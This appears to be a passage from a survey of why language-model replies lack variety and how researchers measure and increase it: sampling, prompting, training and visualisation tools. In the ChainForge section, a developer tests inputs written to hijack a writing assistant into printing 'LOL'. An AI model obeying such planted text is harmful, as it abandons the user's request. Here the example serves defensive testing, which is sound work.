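Raising the temperature is the oldest remedy, but it makes replies less coherent. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why it adds so little variety relative to the coherence lost. They call a token valid if the reply can still turn out well after it, and they identify two problems with how models distribute probability over tokens.

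The first problem is the order in which the model ranks tokens. In a story-writing test with a Qwen model, valid tokens were scattered among invalid ones far down the ranking. A cut-off such as top-p keeps the top of the ranking and discards the rest, so it either loses good tokens or lets in bad ones. The losses compound over a reply. If every cut-off keeps 80% of the good continuations, only 11% are still reachable after ten choices (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

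The second is the shape of the probability distribution. A few top tokens have most of the probability, and much of the probability that a higher temperature takes from them goes to the many poor tokens ranked far below. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that an idealized model, in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, loses at least about half the variety at each step with a real choice if almost every reply must be valid.

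Min-p, a newer cut-off, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With tokens at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 and a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.06, so min-p keeps the first three. If the top token had a probability of only 0.05, the threshold would fall to 0.005 and many more tokens could qualify. Min-p is meant to allow more options when no token is very likely, so that users can raise the temperature without getting nonsense.

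Researchers disagree about whether min-p gives more varied replies. Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, reported that it did, partly on the basis of human ratings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reanalysed those ratings the same year and reported that the original analysis left out a third of the collected scores and used statistical tests that didn't hold up. They also reported that neither that study nor a second one showed min-p doing better than ordinary sampling or top-p on quality, variety or the balance between them. Some of the same researchers cite this reanalysis to argue that min-p's failure in the hivemind study isn't evidence that only training can help. Because of the shared authorship, their argument doesn't independently confirm the reanalysis.

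In a separate comparison, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried many temperatures and cut-offs for each method and reported the most varied result with at least 80% of replies valid.

| Method | Variety by embeddings (higher is more varied) | Word overlap between replies (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-k (keep a fixed number of tokens) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
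| Only tokens judged valid, for the first two steps | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Min-p scores slightly higher than top-p and lower than the much simpler top-k. But the embedding scores have a reported spread of 0.11 to 0.15, larger than any gap between neighbouring rows, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The method in the last row is impractical because another model had to judge in advance which tokens would lead to a valid reply. Its high score suggests that the model's distribution contains good alternatives but that a cut-off based on rank tends to miss them. Sampling settings also don't help users of models that ignore them.

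### Rewording the request

Anyone can change a prompt, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic. The first asked for a "creative" metaphor, and the second asked for an original, memorable one without clichés. The third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain. The fourth cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. They chose the wordings in advance and tried them on the same 15 models and 12 topics as the plain prompt.

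Every rewording raised the embedding measures of variety. The poet version raised them most, increasing the effective rank from 17.4 to 28.9 within the average model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models together.

The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled each reply's core idea, the effective number of ideas per topic was 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, the highest of any wording. No wording made a statistically significant difference. The smallest *p*-value was 0.39, which is what a sign test on 12 topics gives when 8 improve and 4 get worse. Ten would have had to improve to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

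With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labelling model could classify, but the share of replies it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The unclassified replies could be fresh comparisons that fit no existing label, or ornate sentences with no clear idea in them. Someone would have to read them to find out. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test quality, so we don't know whether these rewordings make the replies worse. For the teacher with thirty pupils, asking for an original metaphor is worth trying because it takes little effort, but the evidence that it would produce different ideas is much weaker than the evidence that it would change the wording.

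### Asking for several answers at once

If a prompt asks for one metaphor, the most probable reply may be a river every time. If it asks for five different metaphors, even the most probable reply has to include four others. Verbalized sampling builds on this by asking the model for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. A user or a program can then draw one of them.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalized sampling on creative writing. Two small models each wrote 30 long passages for every prompt. The method raised the average distance between passages by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 over ordinary prompting, depending on the model and the dataset. Quality scores from two LLM judges also rose, by 1 to 7 points out of 100, so the extra variety did not appear to reduce quality in this test.

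Asking for probabilities may add little to verbalized sampling. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all possible answers. Their score, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. Fifty answers of which 40 are distinct, with an average quality of 3 out of 10, would score 24%. On one set of open-ended prompts, a small Llama model scored 10.0% with the plain request and 9.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. GPT-4o scored 11.0% and 8.7%. The prompt from the original verbalized sampling paper did no better with either model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for many answers, though this test scored whole lists and did not measure how varied the replies are when a program draws one answer from each list.

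Long lists lower the quality of answers. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from models chosen at random. When they asked for one answer at a time, 13.7 of the 50 were distinct and the average quality was 4.9 out of 10. When they asked for all the answers in one list, 27.8 were distinct but the average quality was 3.7. Answers also got shorter, and the later ones tended to be worse. A list suits someone who wants ideas and will discard most of them, while someone who plans to use the first usable answer does better by asking for one.

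### Using more than one model

Different models are good at different requests, so choosing the right one for each request can add variety. A router is a small program that predicts which model will answer a request best. Liu and colleagues trained one to choose among 18 open models, using 700 requests for which they had scored 50 answers from every model.

On new requests from the same source, the router reached 26.3% diversity coverage, compared with 23.8% for the best overall model. Choosing the best model for each request, with the scores already known, would have given 33.0%, so the router closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the two. The 33.0% figure is probably too high, because the highest of 18 scores is likely to be high partly by chance. On a different set of prompts, the same router raised coverage from 38.6% to 39.3%, which wasn't a statistically significant gain.

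The router raised average quality from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 10, but answering took two to three times longer because it often chose larger models. The single model with the best diversity coverage was OLMo 2 1B, the smallest in its family, which gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 at an average quality of only 3.0. Diversity coverage is higher for many mediocre answers than for a few excellent ones, so a user who wants one good metaphor would rank the models differently.

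*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines two models on every request. A base model supplies variety by writing several candidates, and a post-trained model picks one that fits but may not rewrite it. In tests on imitating people in conversation, these pairs of models had the best overall accuracy and diversity. But imitating a person's next message is a different task from answering a request well, and the system has to write several candidates for each reply and discard all but one.

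### Rewarding variety during training

If reinforcement learning narrows replies because the reward doesn't measure variety, developers can add variety to the reward. But a model could then increase its reward by writing nonsense. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a training method that tries to prevent this. Unlike *Verbalized Sampling* and the rewordings, MoDA changes the model itself.

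During training, the model answers every prompt six times. Each time, it receives a different instruction of the form "You are role 1" or "You are role 2", with no description of what the role is like. The reward for reply *i* is roughly

$$r_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(y_i, y_j)}{2} - \text{penalties}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is based on a reward model's score, and *λ<sub>q</sub>* and *λ<sub>d</sub>* set the weights of quality and variety. The gate *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reply meets a quality threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold is based on five replies that the original model gave to the same prompt. The remaining factor is the distance to the most similar of the other five replies. If five roles produce nearly the same river metaphor and the sixth produces a tiger metaphor, the river replies get almost no variety bonus, and the tiger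 reply gets a large one if it meets the threshold. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role. After training, a user can supply the role numbers to get varied answers or leave them out to get a single ordinary one.

The method was tested on Qwen3-8B. When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained version gave 40. On NoveltyBench, the average distance between replies rose from 0.224 to 0.470, and quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47. Average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two of the seven account for most of that gain.

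The results look worse when the model reasons before answering. Distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On Infinity-Chat, distance reached 0.909, which implies an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Replies to unrelated prompts typically score about that low, although with a different embedding model, so some of these replies may be off topic. The paper plots variety on Infinity-Chat against accuracy on the general tests and describes MoDA as better on both. But it uses accuracy measured without the roles and variety measured with them, so the comparison can't reveal this problem.

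In one of the paper's examples, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, and it answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model's six roles gave six different books, but four had titles containing "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. At least the first of these is a doubtful answer to the question.

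### Training on varied answers

A developer can also put variety into the fine-tuning examples. For *PRISM*, Xu and colleagues had several models answer each prompt, then picked answers that together covered as many different features as possible. They also added random noise to the internal representation of a few special tokens in the prompt, both during training and afterwards. The model can associate each answer with a noise pattern, so different patterns might lead to different stories. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts.

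| Method | Variety (average distance × 100) | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Original model with verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuning on varied answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Varied answers and noise | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The varied answers account for most of the gain in variety over ordinary fine-tuning, as expected if models copy the spread of their examples. On their own, they lowered quality by about two points. Adding the noise raised quality well above that of ordinary fine-tuning, a surprisingly large effect that other researchers should try to reproduce. Verbalized sampling gave slightly more variety without any training, but its quality was almost nine points lower. Because models wrote the training answers, the method can spread ideas from one model to another, but it can't supply comparisons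 that only people make.

Springer and colleagues look for that wider range in pretraining. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing about it. Before pretraining, a language model adds short tags to the text, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure", and the new model learns to write both. The fine-tuning examples also have tags, but fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict them. The model therefore learns how to write a good reply about a given topic without learning that assistants mostly choose certain topics. When it answers a request, it first writes tags and then a reply that fits them, and the user sees only the reply.

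This method kept entropy at 8.30 in the 2.5-billion-parameter model where it had fallen from 8.56 to 6.88, avoiding about 85% of the loss. The anchored model lost little ability, averaging 62.3% on nine standard tests compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and LLM judges found its stories more varied at the same level of quality. The main drawback is that developers have to tag the text and pretrain the model on it. In a one-billion-parameter model without tagged pretraining, entropy reached only 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore can't fully preserve variety in a model already pretrained without tags, and nobody knows yet whether it works on models as large as commercial ones.

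### Training on what people say

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers that people gave to three large opinion surveys. They compared the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two people's answers match:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the model's probability of giving answer *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the share of people who give it. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means its effective number of answers is half of theirs. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

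Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, whereas here more data raised it to the human level. The results are compatible because training moved the model towards the examples in both cases. Springer's examples were less varied than the base model's replies, while the examples here were more varied than the assistant's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with solutions to programming problems, fine-tuning brought all four models closer to the human level, reducing variety in the two that had started out more varied than human programmers.

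Small datasets can make things worse. One model started close to the human level, but early in training its median ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Chance alone pushes in this direction. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two of them agree half the time. If a model trained on a small sample ends up at 60–40 or 40–60, depending on luck, it is right on average, but two of its answers match 52% of the time in either case. In general, for a model with average error *b*,

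$$\text{expected excess in matching} = \text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The first two terms can't be negative, so they always make a model look too uniform. The last can have either sign, so a model can also turn out too varied.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still disagree with people. If 61% of people say yes and 39% say no, a model that reverses the two shares has a ratio of exactly 1. The experiments also can't show how much the extra variety would lower the quality of a poem or a piece of advice. A survey answer can't be well or badly written, and the programming comparison included any program that the computer could parse, whether or not it solved the problem.

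The largest obstacle to using this method for open-ended questions is getting the data. Surveys have collected answers to the same questions for decades, but no comparable archive exists for metaphors about time. Buying new answers online is risky because language models may have written most of them, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of theirs. Fine-tuning on such answers would train the model to give the kind of answers it already gives.

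## Displays that show many replies at once

By the end of fifty long replies, most readers will have forgotten the first ten. A display can reduce the reader's work by putting matching parts of the replies together. Its designer first has to decide whether to match continuations, whole replies, sentences, single words, or features such as tone.

### Loom: keeping every continuation

Reynolds and McDonell built Loom, a writing tool that lets people work directly on the tree of possible texts. Loom uses GPT-3 to generate several continuations of a passage and keeps them all. A writer can return to any passage, request more continuations from there, edit the text or move a branch. One view shows the tree, and another shows a single passage with everything that leads up to it, so it reads like an ordinary story.

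Such a tree grows exponentially. If every passage has *b* continuations, there are *b<sup>d</sup>* endings after *d* rounds. Three continuations and ten rounds give 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 endings and 88,572 passages in all. At 100 words each, the passages would take about 615 hours to read. A writer who extends only the best of the three each time reads 30 passages, but those 30 reflect the writer's taste as well as the model's tendencies.

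Loom can also limit branching to places where more than one token is reasonably likely. The software draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a fork where one token has a probability of 99% will nearly always get one branch, while a fork with the river at 80% and the thief at 20% will get two. This keeps the tree smaller, but the river and the thief look equally common unless the display shows their probabilities. Loom therefore suits a writer exploring possible continuations, but not an evaluator measuring how often a model would produce each one.

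Five people tested early versions of Loom and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported a new sense of creative freedom, but Reynolds and McDonell didn't compare Loom with an ordinary text editor. They warn that too much information can overwhelm writers, and they found that people became passive when generating text was easier than editing it.

Reynolds and McDonell's phrase for language models, "multiverse generators", would fit almost any system with many possible moves. A chess program scores the legal moves in a position, and a simple formula can turn the scores into probabilities, which gives a branching tree of possible games. Few people would find that tree profound, so the phrase may owe some of its appeal to how easily we read meaning into text. The tool is still useful, as trees of variations are to chess players. But a chess program can discard most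 branches because they lose, while stories have no such test, so a person has to choose which branches to discard.

### Whole replies in a grid

A tree that grows from one opening doesn't help much with comparing prompts or models. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *ChainForge*, describe a free tool that sends many prompts to many models and arranges the replies side by side or in a table. The number of replies is roughly

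$$\text{prompts} \times \text{models} \times \text{replies per prompt}$$

In their example, a developer is building a writing assistant and worries that users could hijack it. She combines three commands, such as "shorten this text", with four texts that try to make the model print "LOL" instead. That makes 12 prompts, and she gets three replies to each prompt from each of four models, or 144 replies in total. Two users of the tool called this the "multiverse problem".

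The developer doesn't have to read all 144, because software can check whether each one starts with "LOL" and plot the results. ChainForge is most useful when a check like this exists. Without one, users have to read the replies in each cell, and three replies are too few to show what a model usually says. About half of the 21 people who tried ChainForge in the laboratory never reached the stage of using automatic checks and instead kept trying prompts, reading replies and revising.

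### Matching sentences and phrases

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) extended ChainForge to help people read between ten and a few hundred replies. They first interviewed eight people who worked with language models. All eight read replies by hand, and one had printed out a thousand.

The display keeps the full text of every reply and adds colour. One setting highlights long runs of words that several replies share. Another highlights the five most distinctive words in each reply, those that are frequent there but rare in the other replies. A third setting, Positional Diction Clustering, groups sentences from different replies that use similar words and appear at a similar point. Readers can see each group in its own colour or stack its sentences in a list, with repeated words in grey.

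Gero and colleagues tested the display on 24 graduate students, who also used a plain list. When the students chose and edited one of nine rewritten emails, the display made no significant difference to their speed or satisfaction with the result. In a harder task, they read 25 replies from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4 and wrote down as many differences between the models as they could. They found significantly more with the new display, but they also worked longer (9.7 minutes compared with 8.8), so some of the gain may come from persistence. Counting the differences people listed doesn't show whether the same differences would appear in another fifty replies.

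In separate case studies, participants brought their own work. One, who was writing prompts for journalistic feedback, found that her prompt failed in one reply out of 50. Someone who read the usual five to ten replies would probably have missed the failure.

The colours help most when replies follow a common template, as emails and lists of advice do. A participant generating poems and stories saw no matching sentences because the replies had too little in common. Another weakness of the stacked view is that it takes sentences out of context. A participant comparing arguments about trademarks couldn't tell what the sentences meant on their own.

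### GROVE: merging replies word by word

With coloured text, people still have to look at every reply. After the interviews described earlier, Reif and colleagues designed GROVE to merge the replies into one graph. It works in five steps:

1. The software splits each reply into words. Users can choose to split at commas or sentence endings instead.
2. It turns each reply into a chain, with an arrow from every word to the next.
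3. It compares words from different replies and merges those that are similar enough. The score is the cosine similarity of the words' embeddings, minus a penalty of 1/20 for every place by which their positions differ. By default, two words merge if they score above 0.5, unless the merger would create a loop. For very common words such as "the", the software compares the neighbouring words instead.
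4. It joins unbranched stretches into single blocks of text.
5. It draws the graph from left to right, with a separate line for every reply. Blocks that occur in more replies are larger and tend to lie nearer the middle.

Take three replies to the prompt about time:

- Time is a river that forgives nothing.
- Time is a thief that steals everything.
- Time is a river that carries everything.

For simplicity, this example leaves out the rule for common words and merges only identical words. The graph reduces the 21 words in the three lines to eight blocks. It starts with a large block, "Time is a", which all three lines pass through. Two lines go on to "river" and one to "thief". All three meet again at "that", then separate into "forgives nothing", "steals" and "carries", and the last two meet at "everything".

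A fork shows where replies start to differ, and a meeting point shows where they use the same words again. The thickness of a bundle of lines shows how many replies share that wording. A reader can follow a single line from start to finish to see which sentences are actual replies. The blocks alone would allow six sentences, including "Time is a thief that forgives nothing", which isn't one of the replies.

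Merging similar words simplifies the graph but can hide differences. If "nothing" and "everything" had a similarity of 0.6, the default setting would merge them, even though they are opposites. One slider changes the similarity threshold, and another fades out rare words, which makes the main pattern clearer by hiding the outliers that the interviewed researchers cared about. Users can also click on a word to pick out the replies that contain it, or open the full replies as a list.

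The graph makes stock phrases easy to spot. Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of a made-up historical figure, and the graph shows that most of the figures are called Elara.

### Does the graph help?

Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments, with 47, 44 and 40 participants. Participants acted as game designers and looked at descriptions of fantasy monsters or places, once as a graph and once as a plain list. In the first experiment, they saw pairs of sets generated at temperatures 0.1 apart and judged which set was more varied. In the second, they answered questions about 20 replies to one prompt, such as which name occurred most often. In the third, they compared 20 replies to each of two hidden prompts, for instance deciding which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

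The table shows the average difference between the graph and the list, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It covers only people who completed the task with both displays.

| Task | People compared | Accuracy with graph, relative to list | Time with graph, relative to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which set is more varied | 36 | 12 points higher (3 to 21 higher) | 10.9 seconds less per question (21.8 less to 0.1 more) |
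| Answer questions about one set | 26 | 5.7 points lower (9.8 to 1.5 lower) | 1.0 minute more (0.4 less to 2.4 more) |
| Find differences between two prompts | 40 | 10 points lower (16 to 4 lower) | 58 seconds more (16 less to 132 more) |

All three differences in accuracy are statistically significant, but none of the differences in time are. The graph helped people judge overall variety, while the list was better for details. The second result is less certain because 18 of the 44 participants ran out of time on one display and dropped out of the comparison.

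The first experiment's answer key is imperfect because it always counts the set with the higher temperature as more varied. A step of 0.1 is small, and the other set may sometimes vary more by chance. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how subtle such a step can be. Its monitoring system sends a model 800 short requests at a time and compares the replies with an earlier batch. It detected a switch to another model in the next batch, but needed 18 batches to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Random errors in the key don't undermine the experiment's result, since they would make the graph's advantage look smaller than it is. A more serious limitation is that the graph displays word choice, which temperature directly changes. People might do no better with the graph if they had to notice that ten differently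 worded stories share a plot.

In the third experiment, people were better at comparing how common names were and estimating percentages when they used the list. This is more surprising, because the size of a block is supposed to show how common a word is. The blocks may have worked less well because a name can appear in several of them if it occurs at different points in different replies.

In all three experiments, people said the graph was better for understanding the range of replies, even though in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list. About 80% liked the idea of combining the graph and the list. GROVE does combine them, but the experiments tested each one separately. They also used a plain list, so we don't know whether the graph would work better than the coloured text that Gero and colleagues designed.

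### Visual Fingerprints: comparing recurring choices

Two replies can make the same point in the same tone without sharing a phrase. Alnouri and colleagues therefore compare replies by their features instead of their words. Their display, Visual Fingerprints, draws a heatmap for each set-up a user wants to compare, such as a model or a wording of the prompt. Each column is one reply, each row is a feature, and the colour of a cell shows how strongly the reply has that feature.

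The features come from three separate analyses. For topics, software groups the sentences of all the replies by content. For style, it counts grammatical features, such as the present tense or questions with "what" and "why", and finds which tend to occur together. For format, it counts headings, lists and other markers. A language model then names the topics and styles. The software analyses all the set-ups together, so the rows mean the same thing in every heatmap.

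Alnouri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye. They collected 50 replies from the ordinary model and 50 from the model in each of two roles, an African person and a physically disabled person. The heatmaps for the two roles contain extra topics that are stereotypes, such as having no access to telescopes. Refusals appear as nearly empty columns. A row coloured in many columns shows that the model repeats a stereotype, which a reader might dismiss as an accident after seeing only one reply.

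The heatmaps don't show whether a reply is right. The telescope in the question is 100 times as wide as the pupil, so it gathers 10,000 times as much light, but a reply with the wrong number could cover the same topics as a correct one. Each topic's cell also depends only on the sentence that fits the topic best, so one passing remark can look the same as five paragraphs.

Alnouri and colleagues chose examples from earlier studies to see whether the heatmaps would show known patterns, and the heatmaps mostly did. But the researchers didn't test the display on users, so there is no evidence yet that other people would read the heatmaps correctly. The topics also become too narrow and noisy as the number of replies grows. *Evalet* (2025) describes a related display that groups fragments of replies by their function, such as what a passage contributes to a criterion the user cares about.

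### Testing whether two sets of replies differ

Any two sets of replies will look somewhat different, even if they come from the same prompt and model. Suppose a river appears in 8 of 10 replies to one wording and 3 of 10 replies to another. One way to check whether chance could explain this is to pool all 20 replies and split them at random into two groups of ten. The groups differ by five or more in the number of replies with a river in 7% of all possible splits. The difference therefore isn't significant at the usual 5% level, even though it looks convincing on a screen.

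This is a permutation test, and it works with any measure of difference. With many replies, software can't try every deal, so it shuffles the pile *B* times and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

As *Open CDLM* (2026) points out, *p* can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), so 99 shuffles can't give a result below 0.01.

For longer replies, researchers need a measure that doesn't require anyone to label them. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *k* is the similarity of two replies, and a bar means the average over pairs, then

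$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(A, A) + \bar{k}(B, B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A, B)$$

The MMD is close to zero when replies from different sets are as similar as replies from the same set. Suppose the similarity score *k* is 1 for two replies that make the same comparison and 0 otherwise. If model A splits 80–20 between the river and the thief and model B splits 50–50, the MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.18. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) combines this measure with shuffling to test whether machine-made works are distinctive, a question in intellectual property law.

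Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the MMD to check whether companies that host open models were serving the original versions. Their similarity score counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. With ten replies per prompt on average, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time, and it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. But the test pooled 25 prompts, or 250 replies from each source, so it would detect much less with ten replies to a single prompt.

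Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use embeddings to compare the similarities between pairs of original replies with the similarities between original and new replies. This method can miss a large change. If the original replies split evenly between the river and the thief and the new ones all use the river, half the pairs match in both comparisons, so the measure finds almost no difference. It would detect the reverse change, from all rivers to an even split. The MMD is 0.5 in both directions, so it is the safer choice for detecting mode collapse.

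All these tests assume the replies are independent and the labels "A" and "B" would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. Collecting one set on Monday and the other on Friday can break the second assumption, because a company may change its service in between. Leshin and colleagues found that one company's version of the open model Kimi K2 changed detectably almost every time they checked it in November 2025. Alternating requests between the two prompts mostly avoids this problem.

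A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two sets of replies are the same. In one experiment by Rauba and colleagues, GPT-4's answers to a healthcare question changed detectably when it played a comedian but not when it played a robot from the future. The test of the robot role may have had too few replies, or the embeddings may have missed a difference. Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. Someone who compares 20 wordings that all have the same effect has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%, and a permutation test then needs at least 399 shuffles to reach that level.

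Even a real difference between replies may not have the cause the researcher had in mind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The model was sensitive to wording in general, and the experiment gave no evidence that gender mattered more. Likewise, anyone who finds that rude prompts get different replies should check how much the replies to two equally polite prompts differ.

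### Long and loosely structured replies

GROVE works well for translations of the same poem, which are similar in length and say the same things in the same order, but not for stories. When Reif and colleagues asked for stories about Seattle at a temperature of 1, the lines separated early and rarely met again, so the graph became unreadable. Adding more replies makes this worse, since each one adds another line.

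The formula for merging words helps explain why. Suppose two replies are identical except that one begins "Here is an original metaphor about time that you might like:". Every shared word is then 11 places later in that reply, so even identical words score at most 1 − 11/20, or 0.45. That is below the default threshold, so the graph shows two separate replies. Splitting the text into sentences removes the shift, because the opening ends in a colon and so becomes part of the first sentence, but then whole sentences have to be similar to merge.

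Thirty essays on whether we should fear death would be difficult for all of these displays. Loom would let a reader follow one essay's alternatives, but not compare thirty finished ones. ChainForge would line them up, but the user would still have to read them. Coloured sentences would mostly highlight stock openings and shared quotations. Visual Fingerprints would probably handle the length best, and could show that most essays discuss loss and few discuss religion. But an essay that defends Epicurus and one that defends Nagel could have nearly the same topics, style and format. To see where such essays disagree, a reader needs a map that branches by assumption instead of by wording.

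## Mapping answers by the decisions behind them

Two people can analyse the same data without making a mistake and still reach opposite conclusions. Statisticians have a method for showing how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Ye and colleagues adapted it to questions such as "Should we fear death?", where the choices concern framing and values instead of data.

### One set of marks, eight results

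Suppose a teacher wants to know whether pupils who used a chatbot wrote better essays. Four pupils used one and got marks of 58, 62, 66 and 78. Five didn't, and got 26, 60, 66, 68 and 70. A tenth pupil, who got 46, used the chatbot only to check spelling.

The teacher has to decide whether to count the tenth pupil as a user, whether to keep the mark of 26, which belongs to an unfinished essay, and whether to compare averages or medians. Each choice has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible analyses. The table shows how many marks higher the chatbot users scored in each.

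| Tenth pupil | Unfinished essay | Difference in averages | Difference in medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Kept | +4 | −4 |
| User | Dropped | −4 | −5 |
| Non-user | Kept | +10 | +1 |
| Non-user | Dropped | +4 | −2 |

Four results favour the chatbot users and four favour the others. A teacher could report only the +10 or only the −5 without making an error that a reader could find. The full table also shows how much each choice changes the result. Switching from averages to medians, for example, lowers it in every row, by 1 to 9 marks.

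The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. In a passage quoted in *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), they point out that it affects even a researcher who runs only one analysis, because that researcher might well have made other choices if the data had looked different.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, propose running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results, which they call a multiverse analysis. Their example comes from research on whether women's fertility affects their religious and political attitudes. That research found that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in committed relationships. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019), in *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis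 (and a few other things)*, give the finding's *p*-value as 0.012, so a pattern that strong would turn up about once in 80 studies if there were no real difference. But the researchers first had to decide which women counted as highly fertile and which as single, and other reasonable rules would have produced other data sets. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. This is a reason to report all the results.

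### Choosing the dimensions first

Multiverse analysis starts from choices that an analyst can list, but for a creative request, someone has to come up with the choices first. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing system that has a language model do this. The model first proposes dimensions along which replies to the user's prompt could differ, then writes replies for particular positions on those dimensions. The user picks one or two dimensions, and the display arranges the replies along them.

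For the metaphor about time, the dimensions might be what time is compared to, the mood and the length. Four comparisons, three moods and two lengths would give 24 combinations. If the system wrote one reply for each, a quarter of them would use a river, however often the model uses one when simply asked for a metaphor. A user could put comparison on one axis and mood on the other, and see a cheerful metaphor about a thief beside a gloomy one. But the grid can include only options the model proposes. If it never proposes a tiger, the grid will have no column for tigers, and nothing in it will show that one is missing.

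A grid also works only if the choices can be freely combined, which is often untrue of ideas. Ye and colleagues compare the two cases on their project website. Their data-analysis example has six ways of handling outliers, six transformations and six sets of control variables, and nearly all of the 216 combinations make sense. Their example about death also has three lists of six: what the question depends on, what death is, and what follows about fear. But someone who decides that death is nothing to us can't easily conclude that fearing it is rational. An earlier choice rules out some later ones and raises questions that people who chose differently don't need to answer, so the structure has to be a tree.

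### Two paths through the question about death

Ye and colleagues call their tree a conceptual multiverse, and it has four kinds of parts. A *state* is a set of notes on what the reasoning has settled so far, and the first state is just the user's question. A *step* is an instruction that adds to or changes the notes. An *option* describes a step in plain language, stating what the user would accept by choosing it. A *decision* is a question together with its options.

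In one example, the first decision is how to investigate whether we should fear death. One option is to ask whether death harms the person who dies, on the grounds that fear is a response to expected harm. The step for this option writes three notes into the state, which record the method, the plan (ask what harm death does, to whom and when) and what will count as evidence, such as arguments about whether harm requires someone to exist.

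The next decision is whether death harms the person who dies. On the Epicurean view, death leaves nobody to harm, so fear of being dead is irrational. On the deprivation view, which Nagel defended, death takes away the goods we would otherwise have had, so we should fear it. Essays defending these two answers could easily share their vocabulary, topics and tone. The tree shows exactly where the answers disagree, because they share the first decision and split at the second.

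A user can also go back and change the first decision, for example by starting with how it feels to know that we will die, including the dread and the avoidance. This can lead to the answer that death gives life its urgency and meaning, and that to fear death is to misunderstand what it does for us. This answer conflicts with the deprivation view but doesn't address whether death harms the dead. If a chatbot listed both views in consecutive paragraphs, they would look like competing answers to the same question, although they answer different questions.

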